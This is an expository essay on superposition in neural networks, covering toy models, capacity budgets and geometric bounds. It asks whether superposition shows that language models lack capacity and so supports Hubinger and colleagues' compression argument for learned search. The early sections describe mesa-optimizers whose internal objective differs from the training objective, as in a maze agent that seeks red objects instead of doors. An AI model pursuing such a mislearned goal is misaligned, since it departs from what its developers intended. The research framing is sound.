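# Superposition as evidence that language models are short of representational capacity

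## Superposition and the compression argument for learned search

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the language a passage is written in. A layer with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents more than m features, some of them must overlap. When the network reads one of these overlapping features, it also picks up a little of the others.

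Researchers study superposition mainly because it makes trained networks hard to interpret. It also bears on whether training tends to produce networks that search for good actions or networks that store many ready responses, which is a question in AI safety. One argument for search rests on compression. A search procedure can take much less capacity to store than the responses it replaces, so a network with limited capacity should learn the procedure. If superposition shows that language models are short of capacity, it gives this argument some support from real networks.

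### Features as directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that might come next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of m numbers for each token, called the activation vector, where m is the width of the layer. Geometrically, the vector is a point in m-dimensional space.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) sets out the account of features that most of this literature uses. Each feature has a fixed direction in activation space and a strength that depends on the input and is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding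 the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". A feature may be a very complicated function of the text, since the account only requires the last step, from strengths to activation vector, to be linear.

The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, which defines features as the properties that would have neurons of their own in a sufficiently large model. (A neuron is a single entry of the activation vector, at a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately.) This choice is reasonable, but it makes an imagined larger network the standard of comparison, so a real network with fewer neurons than features seems short of capacity from the outset.

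Suppose a layer has two dimensions but the network must represent three features, which are whether the text is in French, mentions a chess move, or is computer code. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so they overlap. The most even arrangement points them at the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues give this triangle as the best arrangement for three features that are equally important and equally rare. To read a feature, project the activation vector onto that feature's direction. If only French is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for French and −½ for each of the others. These two false readings are interference, the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another. A function that turns negative numbers into zero removes the interference completely in this case. If French and chess are both active at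 strength 1, the readings are ½ for each of them and −1 for code, so the two active features register at half their proper strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so the network cannot distinguish this input from one with none of the features.

Superposition works well when the features rarely occur together. This condition is called sparsity, and it means that only a small number k of the n features are active on any one input. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that features began to share dimensions as the data became sparser.

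Superposition is also easier in high dimensions. A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that the directions from the origin to random corners of a hypercube centred there are generally almost perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two such directions typically overlap by about 1/64 as much as two identical directions would. When few features are active, errors of that size are tolerable.

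The same note distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated properties. Researchers have observed polysemanticity in vision models, for example, where some neurons respond both to images connected with poetry and to images of dice. When researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an earlier language model, the explanations accounted for more than half of a neuron's variation in only 5,203 cases, under 2 per cent. A poor score can reflect polysemanticity, but it can also mean that the neuron has no discernible pattern or that the explainer is weak. Superposition is one hypothesis about why polysemanticity occurs. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

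A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If a layer has two neurons and two features at right angles, rotating the features 45 degrees away from the neurons makes each neuron respond to both. But there are still only two features in two dimensions, and rotating the axes back separates them perfectly. No rotation separates the features in the triangle. Superposition can also occur where it makes little sense to talk about neurons, such as in a word embedding, whose individual entries have no special status.

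### Search, lookup and description length

The compression argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective that the system itself represents. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does no searching because its designer already did it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that score well on a training objective, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the network it finds also runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The term refers to the whole network, not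 to a smaller agent inside it.

They worry about mesa-optimizers because the objective inside the network may differ from the one used in training. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

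The alternative to search is a lookup policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation by storing many case-specific responses or heuristics. The extreme case is a tabular model, which learns the output for every input separately and, as Hubinger and colleagues note, can never be a mesa-optimizer. Language models may contain something similar. In a discussion of how a model could recite memorized text, Anthropic, where most of the *Toy Models* team worked, begins with the "naive idea" of a lookup table built out of neurons. Most lookup policies would be looser than a table, consisting of rules of thumb that each cover a range of cases. Hubinger and colleagues thought many models of their day were likely to take this form. Their reason was that developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, so it made sense for training to do the optimizing and leave behind a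 network of well-tuned heuristics.

The argument compares the sizes of the two kinds of policy by description length, the number of bits needed to specify a program or policy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discussing Hubinger's use of simplicity, describes a neural network's description length as the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that its weights implement. A network with billions of weights could therefore, in principle, have a short description in this sense if the weights implemented a short algorithm.

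The argument is that some tasks require a very complex policy, while base optimizers tend to favour learned algorithms of low complexity. Other things being equal, training therefore favours a compressed version of the policy that exploits the general structure of the task instead of memorizing outputs. A mesa-optimizer is one such version, because its weights only have to encode a way of finding the policy when the situation arises. The weights can also encode less prior knowledge, because the network can determine at run time which features of its surroundings matter.

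Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A learner that must output a path from start to finish can store it turn by turn. If the path passes 5,000 junctions with two ways forward at each, the list takes 5,000 bits. A general procedure for solving mazes (try a branch, back up at a dead end, try the next) takes the same few lines of code however long the maze is. Once the maze is long enough that the procedure is shorter than the list, a base optimizer that selects for short programs might find a solver for all mazes even though it has trained on only one. The difference is larger with a thousand mazes, because the stored list becomes about a thousand times longer while the procedure stays the same length.

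How much a model can compress by learning search depends on the task. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, plays well in all of them, so learning it can replace a lot of memorization. Noughts and crosses has simple rules for perfect play, so search would save nothing. A classifier trained on random noise has no structure to exploit and can only memorize.

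Hubinger and colleagues also argue for search from the diversity of the environment, and that argument needs no shortage of room. Suppose that an environment has E different situations, each of which requires its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Building a network that can do x bits of searching at run time uses up f(x) of the budget, and training has to spread what is left over all E situations. The total optimization in each situation is then largest at

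$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{E} + x \right)$$

Each extra bit of run-time search adds a full bit in every situation, so it is worth having as long as training uses fewer than E bits to produce it. A larger E therefore favours search. They call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The toy model does not include the size of the network, so evidence about capacity would not affect it, whereas the compression argument may depend on such evidence.

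### Why room matters

The compression argument needs some pressure that makes training favour short policies, and critics dispute that gradient descent exerts the right one. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the relevant part of their paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues list three possible sources. Designers may penalise complexity, for instance by penalising large weights or making parts of the network share weights. The architecture may favour simple functions even without a penalty. Finally, a model can be small enough that its size limits the complexity of the functions it can represent. Training that selects for performance will then "squeeze out" as much as it can below that limit, which favours compressed policies.

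Of these, only the limit on size depends on a shortage of capacity. A network with room to spare could store the long list of turns as easily as the maze solver, so its size would not push training toward the solver. Greater size can also favor search, as the forum version discusses under a separate heading, because the wider the range of algorithms a model can implement, the more likely that range is to include a mesa-optimizer. A very small network may be under heavy pressure to compress but still be unable to run a search.

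This appears to make the growth of language models a problem for the argument. If lack of room drives compression, adding room should reduce the pressure to compress. *Inductive biases stick around*, a follow-up post on the paper's argument, addresses why the simplicity of mesa-optimizers, which are compressed policies, should still matter as models grow. Its answer relies on double descent, not on a lack of room. In double descent, error on new data first falls as models grow, rises around the size at which they can just fit their training data perfectly, and then falls again. Beyond that size every model fits the data, so the post attributes the further gains to an inductive bias, a tendency of the training process to favour some solutions over others. If that bias favours simplicity, larger models would be simpler in the relevant sense despite their extra weights.

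Superposition seems to offer more direct evidence that large models are short of room after all. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) observes that a language model must distinguish more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. At a width of 4,000 dimensions, that is more than twelve tokens per dimension. The paper concludes that width inevitably limits the quality of the representations and so contributes to the model's loss, the measure of its prediction error. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, also treats width as a geometric limit and develops a way to estimate how many nearly perpendicular directions a model of a given width can support. Elhage and colleagues' description of superposition invites the same reading. They suggest that a network in superposition may be a noisy simulation of a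 larger, sparser one, and a network would presumably simulate a larger version of itself only if it had too few neurons.

*Superposition Without Compression* (Butterworth, 2025) reports "numerous claims" that polysemantic neurons show neural networks to be underparameterised, meaning they have too few parameters for what they must represent. Butterworth urges caution about this inference. A commenter on his post objected that he was treating superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing, and he accepted the correction. The claims, as he reports them, also conflate the two.

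### The inference in four steps

Superposition supports the case for learned search only if four separate claims hold. If any of them fails, the compression argument could still rest on a complexity penalty or an inductive bias, but superposition would no longer be evidence for it.

1. **Language models hold more features than dimensions.** Polysemantic neurons are not enough to show this, as the rotated pair of features makes clear, and neither is the richness of the world. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* imagines an environment with ten million features and a model of width 10,000. The model might represent a million of them, which would be superposition on a large scale, or it might need only ten. What counts is the number that the model itself represents.

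2. **They do so because dimensions are scarce.** Scarcity here means that width is a binding constraint, a limit whose relaxation would lower the network's loss. Overlap could have another origin. Butterworth suggests that tangled arrangements vastly outnumber tidy ones among the solutions with low loss, so that training would usually land on a tangled one even in a network with capacity to spare.

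3. **The scarce resource is the one that limits the length of a learned policy.** Superposition concerns activation vectors, which hold what the network represents about the text in front of it. A stored policy resides in the weights. The two quantities grow at different rates: a square matrix that connects two layers of width m contains m² weights, so doubling the width quadruples the weights. A network might be pressed for dimensions in its activations and still have plenty of weights in which to store a long list of responses.

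4. **The scarcity persists in large models.** Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. If the shortage eases as models grow, superposition in small networks says little about the systems that the argument concerns. Larger models do have more dimensions, but they may also represent more features, and the outcome depends on which of the two grows faster and on how much loss the remaining overlap still causes.

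## How a small network comes to share dimensions among features

The clearest support for the idea that networks share dimensions because dimensions are scarce comes from very small networks trained on artificial data. The researchers choose the features, how often each one is active and how much it matters, so they don't have to guess what the network represents. Most later work starts from the model that Elhage and colleagues built.

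### The model and its loss

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is inactive with probability 1 − p, in which case its number is zero, and otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small p therefore makes the features sparse. The network multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a hidden vector h = Wx with only m entries, where m is smaller than n. Column i of W, written $w_i$, is the direction of feature i. From the m entries of h, the network then has to rebuild all n of the original numbers:

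$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Multiplying h by $W^\top$ projects it onto each feature's direction, which is how the readings in the triangle example came about. The vector b adds an adjustable offset to each reading, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average over inputs of

$$L = \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature i. Importance stands in for how much a feature would help a real network with its task. A classifier that must tell dog breeds apart, for instance, would gain a lot from a feature for floppy ears.

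To see what the ReLU contributes, Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without it. By adapting earlier work on linear networks, they showed that the loss of such a version comes down to two terms:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-|w_i|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

The first term is the loss from leaving features out. A feature with no direction contributes its full importance, and a feature whose direction has length 1 contributes nothing. The second term is interference, which is zero when all the directions are at right angles and grows with the square of each overlap. In a linear network, adding an extra feature never reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. Training therefore keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are.

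The ReLU prevents some of the interference from causing errors in the output. When p is small enough, almost every input has at most one active feature, and the ReLU removes any negative readings that this feature causes, as in the triangle. A slightly negative offset in b can let the ReLU remove small positive readings too, although it also weakens the true ones. The remaining error comes mainly from interference between features that are active at the same time, which happens rarely when features are sparse.

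### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

In one demonstration, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, it gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was active with probability 0.2, it stored the four most important features as two pairs and dropped the fifth. The two features in each pair shared a dimension and pointed in opposite directions. At a probability of 0.1, the network stored all five features as the corners of a pentagon.

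A network with 20 features and five dimensions behaved similarly. Each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before it. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions first and the most important ones last.

A feature can have a dimension of its own, a share of one, or nothing. The more important it is, the closer it comes to having its own. If all the features become rarer, those that share dimensions interfere with each other less, so more of them fit. If a single feature becomes rarer than the others, leaving it out adds less to the network's error. Five equally important features, each active with probability 0.05, normally form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one of them rarer, its neighbours moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and stored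 the remaining four as two opposite pairs. When one feature was more common than the others, its neighbours moved away from it.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, simplifies it further by making each feature either on (1) or off (0), so the result can be calculated exactly. Suppose the two features are independent and equally important, and each is on with probability p = 0.05.

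The network could give the dimension to the first feature and always read the second as off. Its only error is then a miss of 1 whenever the second feature is on, so the expected squared error is p × 1² = 0.05.

Alternatively, the network could store the two features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and recover the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is on, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and 0. If only the second is on, h is −1 and the outputs are 0 and 1. If neither is on, h and both outputs are 0. The outputs are wrong only when both features are on, because the features cancel and both outputs are 0. The squared error is then 1 for each feature, or 2 in total. Independent features are both on with probability p² = 0.0025, so the expected squared error is 2p² = 0.005.

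With a second dimension, each feature would have its own and the loss would be zero. Adding that dimension would therefore reduce the loss by 0.05 for a network that cannot share dimensions among features, and by 0.005 for one that can.

Each of these figures is a marginal value, the amount by which relaxing a constraint would lower the loss. Width is binding in both cases, but sharing cuts the marginal value of the second dimension to a tenth of what it was. (The 0.05 is slightly too high. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network that drops a feature does better to predict its average, 0.05, than to predict zero. The cost of dropping it is then p(1 − p) = 0.0475.)

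The reduction in error from sharing a dimension depends on the ReLU. The best linear readout of h recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, whatever the value of p. Each feature has variance 0.0475, so losing half the variance of both features gives a total error of 0.0475, the same as dropping one feature.

The error from sharing a dimension also depends on how often the features occur together. If both are on with probability q, sharing adds 2q to the expected error. For two features that never occur together, q is zero, so sharing adds no error and a second dimension would not help. The layer would hold more features than dimensions even though its width was not limiting it. In the trained networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions. Features that always occurred together took directions at right angles where there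 was room, and sometimes merged into one where there was not.

Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip, dropping the first gives p, and sharing gives (1 + I)p². At p = 0.05, sharing gives the lowest loss whenever I is between 1/19 and 19. Below that range the network does best to drop the second feature, and above it the first. The range narrows to between 3/7 and 7/3 at p = 0.3, and disappears at p = 0.5.

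Elhage and colleagues mapped the same three regions in trained networks whose features took values between 0 and 1. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature was active from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They call the map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas, because the best arrangement changes abruptly where one arrangement's loss falls below another's.

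In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the offset b, and found a fourth arrangement that the map leaves out. It occurs when both features are important and often active. Both point the same way, each with a length of about 0.7, so each reading is the average of the two features and does not show which one is present. McGrath also found that the best arrangement shifts smoothly in some places where the map appears to show a jump.

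### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the choice between these outcomes as a budgeting problem. They measure what each feature receives by its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes the feature's own term, so the capacity is 1 if $w_i$ is at right angles to every other direction. A member of an opposite pair has one overlap of −1, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In the triangle, each feature has two overlaps of −½, which gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. A dropped feature has capacity 0 by convention. Shi and colleagues show that this is the same quantity as the "dimensionality" in the original toy-model paper, where features clustered at fractions such as ½, ⅔, ¾ and ⅖.

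The two halves of a pair add up to one dimension, and the three features of a triangle add up to two. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed the width:

$$\sum_i C_i \le m$$

This follows from the table $G = W^\top W$, which lists the overlap between every pair of directions. Each of its n rows is a vector in n-dimensional space, and $C_i$ is the squared cosine of the angle between row i and the i-th coordinate axis. Since W has only m rows, all the rows of G lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The squared cosine between an axis and any vector in that subspace is at most the squared length of the projection of the axis's unit vector onto the subspace. Over all n axes, those squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the $C_i$ add up to at most m.

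Training then has a budget of m to divide among n features, none of which can receive more than 1. Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity never raises the loss and that some matrix W exists for every permitted division. The best division uses the whole budget and satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases}\le \lambda & \text{if feature } i \text{ is dropped } (C_i=0)\\ = \lambda & \text{if it shares } (0<C_i<1)\\ \ge \lambda & \text{if it has its own dimension } (C_i=1)\end{cases}$$

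The left-hand side is the marginal benefit of capacity, the rate at which the loss falls as feature i receives more. It must be equal for all the features that share dimensions, because otherwise moving capacity from a feature that benefits less to one that benefits more would lower the loss. The common value λ is the marginal value of width, the rate at which the loss would fall if width increased. Width is a binding constraint exactly when λ is greater than zero.

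Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns. In the two-feature example, the first half of a dimension lowers a feature's expected loss from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the second half removes only the remaining 0.0025. Giving half a dimension to each of two features therefore lowers the total loss far more than giving a whole dimension to one. If returns increased, the network would do best to give each feature a whole dimension or none, and superposition would not occur.

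λ is different from the rate at which the loss changes with the level of superposition. Elhage and colleagues observe that a trained network should have a level of superposition at which slightly more or slightly less leaves the loss unchanged, and they infer that one could reduce superposition a little with almost no increase in loss. Similarly, a household that divides even a small income sensibly gains nothing by moving a pound from food to rent, but it would still gain from another pound. A network may therefore still be short of width even if slightly reducing its superposition barely changes the loss.

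### When sharing pays

To get exact solutions, Scherlis and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring and gave the network a quantity to compute instead of an input to rebuild. The network must output the sum of $v_i x_i^2$ over all the features, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature i, using only m neurons that each square a weighted sum of the inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

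$$(\kappa-1)\sum_i\left(|w_i|^2-v_i\right)^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of $x_i^4$, which is high when a feature is usually close to zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The first term again penalizes features that the network represents too weakly or not at all, and the second penalizes interference. A larger κ gives more weight to the first term, so representing more features can lower the loss even if it causes more interference.

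Sparse features have high kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p, and its value when active is drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero, its kurtosis is κ = 9/(5p). At p = 0.05, κ is 36.

The best allocation depends on a threshold t, which falls as the budget m grows. Features with an importance of t or more get a dimension each. Features share if their importance satisfies

$$\frac{2t}{\kappa-1} < v_i < t$$

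and the network drops any that fall below this band. With κ = 36, a feature with about a seventeenth of the threshold importance still receives some capacity. As κ falls towards 3, the lower end of the band rises to meet the upper end. At a kurtosis of 3 or less nothing needs to share, and the m most important features simply get a dimension each. For these features κ passes 3 at p = 0.6, close to the p = 0.5 at which sharing stops paying in the on-off example. Shi and colleagues caution that the threshold of 3 belongs to this particular loss and to independent, centred features, so it is not a general test of whether data are sparse enough for superposition.

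The overall pattern is more robust than the exact threshold. Scherlis and colleagues also trained small networks with squaring, ReLU and GELU (a smoother relative of ReLU) as activation functions. In all of them, a feature jumped from no dimension to a full one when sparsity was mild, and passed through a region of sharing dimensions when sparsity was high. But their networks never kept a feature in superposition when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, while the original model did so with six features in three dimensions.

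Their solution can also answer a question that the two-feature example leaves open, which is whether sharing always makes a further dimension less valuable. Take a large number of equally important features, with $v_i$ = 1 and κ = 36. In a network that cannot share, every added dimension lets in one more feature and saves 35 units of loss. In a network that shares, the solution gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(\kappa-1)^2}{\left((\kappa-3)\frac{m}{n}+2\right)^2}$$

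which produces the following figures.

| Features per dimension (n/m) | Loss per feature without sharing | Loss per feature with sharing | Value of another dimension without sharing | Value of another dimension with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.5 | 1.9 | 35 | 7 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 6.5 | 35 | 33 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 11.9 | 35 | 87 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 18.2 | 35 | 184 |

Sharing lowers the loss in every row. With two features per dimension, it cuts the value of adding another dimension to about a fifth of what it would be without sharing, much as in the two-feature example. With ten, it more than doubles that value, because a network that shares can use the new dimension to reduce interference among many crowded features, while one that cannot share uses it for a single feature. Superposition can therefore accompany a mild or severe shortage of width, depending on how rare the features are and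 how many there are per dimension.

### A shortage built into the set-up

These two models provide the best case for interpreting superposition as a response to a binding constraint. When the features are independent and there are enough dimensions for each to have its own, interference and λ are both zero. When there are too few dimensions, λ becomes positive. If the features are also sparse, they begin to share dimensions, and more important features receive more capacity, as they would under rationing. This account predicts which features share dimensions and which ones the network drops, and the behavior of the small trained networks broadly matches these predictions.

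Both models assume a shortage of dimensions from the start. Elhage and colleagues list "More Features Than Neurons" among the three assumptions behind their artificial data, together with sparsity and differences in importance. They reason that a model could usefully represent an enormous number of features, so the imbalance "seems like it must be a central tension" in real networks. That is a plausible judgement, but not a measurement of any network. Scherlis and colleagues also give their networks more features than neurons. Experiments of this kind can show what training does when dimensions are scarce, but not that they are scarce in a language model.

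Using superposition as evidence of scarcity means reasoning backwards from the sharing to its cause. The toy models show that scarcity and sparsity together are enough to produce sharing, but not that scarcity is necessary. Networks with spare width can also end up with features that share neurons, and features that never occur together can share a dimension without raising the loss. Training also does not always find the arrangement with the lowest loss, so a trained network's arrangement is an uncertain guide to the best one. Elhage and colleagues had to train each network with two hidden dimensions several times and keep the best result, because gradient descent had trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another.

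Even if scarcity is the cause, the loss at stake may be tiny. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people as little known as some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably turn up less than once in a million tokens. For two independent features that rare, the on-off calculation gives a loss of 0.000001 from dropping one and 0.000000000002 from having them share a dimension. Sharing therefore makes a second dimension 500,000 times less valuable. But a real layer would have to hold far more than two such features, and crowding makes a further dimension more valuable. In the squaring model with equally important features, sharing reduces the value of a further dimension only up to about 5 features per dimension when p is 0.05, and about 950 when p is one in a million. Judging how much width limits a language model therefore requires knowing how many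 features it represents and how often they occur together, as well as that they overlap.

Width is also the scarce resource in the toy models by design, since the experimenter fixes it and puts no limit on anything else. Elhage and colleagues argue that the more fundamental limit on real networks is the number of arithmetic operations. An ordinary network computes every neuron for every token, including the inactive ones. If it computed only the active ones, it could replace a shared neuron with a separate neuron for each feature without using more operations. This would avoid the interference, so superposition would probably no longer be the best arrangement. They therefore expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons on each token. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction.

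## Which resource runs out: directions, interference, bits or parameters

A layer that is short of width may need room for more directions, less interference among its existing features, more distinguishable states or more weights. Researchers use the word "capacity" for all of these. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities under that name: the ratio n/m; the feature capacities, which add up to at most m; a computational capacity that limits which functions a network can carry out; the least possible overlap between directions; the width that a linear readout needs; the width that a more elaborate decoder needs; and the number of states that a layer can distinguish at finite precision. Several of these depend only weakly on the total number of features, so a layer with a million features may exhaust one resource and use little of another.

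### Directions

The number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which shows how to map n points into a space whose number of dimensions grows only with log n, while nearly preserving the distances between them. Applying the lemma to n perpendicular unit vectors gives n nearly perpendicular ones in the smaller space.

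Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, obtain such directions by tossing coins. Each of a direction's m entries is 1/√m or −1/√m, depending on a toss. The overlap between two of these directions is an average of m random signs, and the chance that it is larger than μ in either direction is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). Adding this chance over all pairs gives a total below 1, so that some set of n directions has no overlap above μ, whenever

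$$n \le e^{m\mu^2/4}$$

At m = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with no overlap above 0.1. Allowing overlaps of 0.15 raises the number to ten billion, and allowing 0.2 raises it above 10¹⁷.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* compares more than fifty thousand tokens with a few thousand dimensions. A layer of width 4,000 has room for fifty thousand directions with no overlap above about 0.104. Some overlap is unavoidable with that many tokens, but the layer is far from running out of directions.

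Whether the network can recover the features depends on how the overlaps between their directions add up. Having enough directions does not guarantee recovery, as the triangle's cancelling directions show.

### The least possible overlap

The Welch bound gives a minimum for the largest overlap among n directions of length 1:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

When n unit-length directions share m dimensions, with n > m, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). This follows from the table of overlaps $G = W^\top W$, where the columns of W are the directions. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. The squared entries of G have the same sum. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves at least n(n − m)/m spread over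 n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, and the largest squared overlap is at least the average.

As n grows, the bound rises towards 1/√m. At m = 4,096, it is 0.011 for two features per dimension and never exceeds 1/64, or about 0.016, however many features there are. Random directions do about as well on average, since their mean squared overlap is exactly 1/m, but the worst few pairs overlap more. Once a layer holds ten features per dimension, adding many more hardly changes the typical overlap between two of them.

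Total overlap grows as features are added. With n features in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others add up to at least n/m − 1 on average, which is 9 with ten features per dimension and 999 with a thousand. But inactive features have strength zero, so only the k active features can interfere with a reading.

### Total features and active features

Suppose that all the directions are random and that k features are active at strength 1. As Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows, each of them adds an error with variance of about 1/m to the reading of any other feature. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to k/m and the standard deviation of the interference is

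$$\sigma = \sqrt{k/m}$$

At m = 4,096, σ is about 0.1 with 41 active features and 0.2 with 164. The formula does not include the total number of features.

The total number of features also matters, because every inactive feature is another chance for a false reading. Suppose the layer holds a million features and the network treats a feature as active when its reading is above ½. With 41 active features, an inactive one has to read five standard deviations above its mean to cross that threshold, which happens about 0.3 times per input across all the features. With 164 active features, the threshold is only two and a half standard deviations away, and about 6,200 inactive features cross it on every input, far outnumbering the active ones. Ten million features with 41 active would give only about three false readings per input. Having ten times as many features therefore produces far fewer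 false readings than having four times as many active at once.

Without the threshold, the readout would do far worse than one that always returned zero, even in the good case of 41 active features. Interference adds 0.01 to the expected squared error of each reading, or 10,000 over the million features, while always returning zero would give a squared error of only 41. A better linear map would not help much. Shi and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, even the best linear map does no better than the linear toy networks, which keep m features and drop the rest. The threshold reduces the error by discarding nearly a million small errors, much as the ReLU does in the toy models.

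Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how wide a layer must be for such a threshold to classify every feature correctly with high probability. The largest of N normally distributed errors is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations from zero. The lowest reading among the k active features must stay above the highest among the n − k inactive ones, and with random directions and a random set of active features this requires a width of about

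$$m \approx k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k}+\sqrt{2\ln (n-k)}\right)^2$$

The formula is exact only in the limit of large k and much larger n. The required width grows roughly in proportion to k but only logarithmically with n. Vompa likewise finds that a width of order k log n is enough for typical inputs. In simulations with widths from 64 to 512 and up to 4,096 features, a normal approximation to the interference predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

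### Guarantees for every input

The calculations so far assume that the interfering errors have random signs and partly cancel. Garg and colleagues instead require one fixed linear map that reads every feature to within a set error, whichever k features are active. Their construction needs a width of order k² log n. In the worst case all the errors have the same sign, so each overlap has to be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. The width needed to keep every overlap below μ grows as 1/μ², and therefore as k².

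They also show that no arrangement of directions can work with far fewer dimensions. Their lower bound is of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), and it holds even if the network reads a feature along a different direction from the one it uses to store it. The proof uses the n × n table of how strongly each reading responds to each feature, which has rank at most m. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with large diagonal entries and very small off-diagonal ones must have high rank, so if m is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. A counting argument then shows that at least 2k other features interfere noticeably with some reading. At least k of them push the reading the same way, and an input that activates those k features makes it fail. Adding an offset and a ReLU does not change the result, because a function that never decreases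 cannot reverse the order of two linear readings that are in the wrong order.

Decoders that work out all the active features jointly need much less width. Several come from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Basis pursuit finds the feature strengths that reproduce the observed activation vector with the smallest sum of absolute values. Matching pursuit finds the feature that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, which also removes the interference it caused, and repeats the search on what is left. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones usually are, basis pursuit exactly recovers every combination of k active features at a width of order k log(n/k).

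The next table lists rough estimates of these widths. The third column uses the construction by Garg and colleagues with a permitted error of ½, which gives 16k² ln n. The fourth uses the formula from Li and colleagues. The fifth uses 2k ln(n/k), which they quote for basis pursuit on typical inputs with no negative strengths and no noise.

| Active features (k) | Total features (n) | Linear readout, every input | Linear readout with threshold, typical input | Basis pursuit, typical input |
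|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 million | 370,000 | 2,600 | 830 |
| 41 | 1 billion | 560,000 | 3,400 | 1,400 |
| 164 | 1 million | 1 million (no sharing) | 11,700 | 2,900 |
| 164 | 1 billion | 8.9 million | 15,200 | 5,100 |

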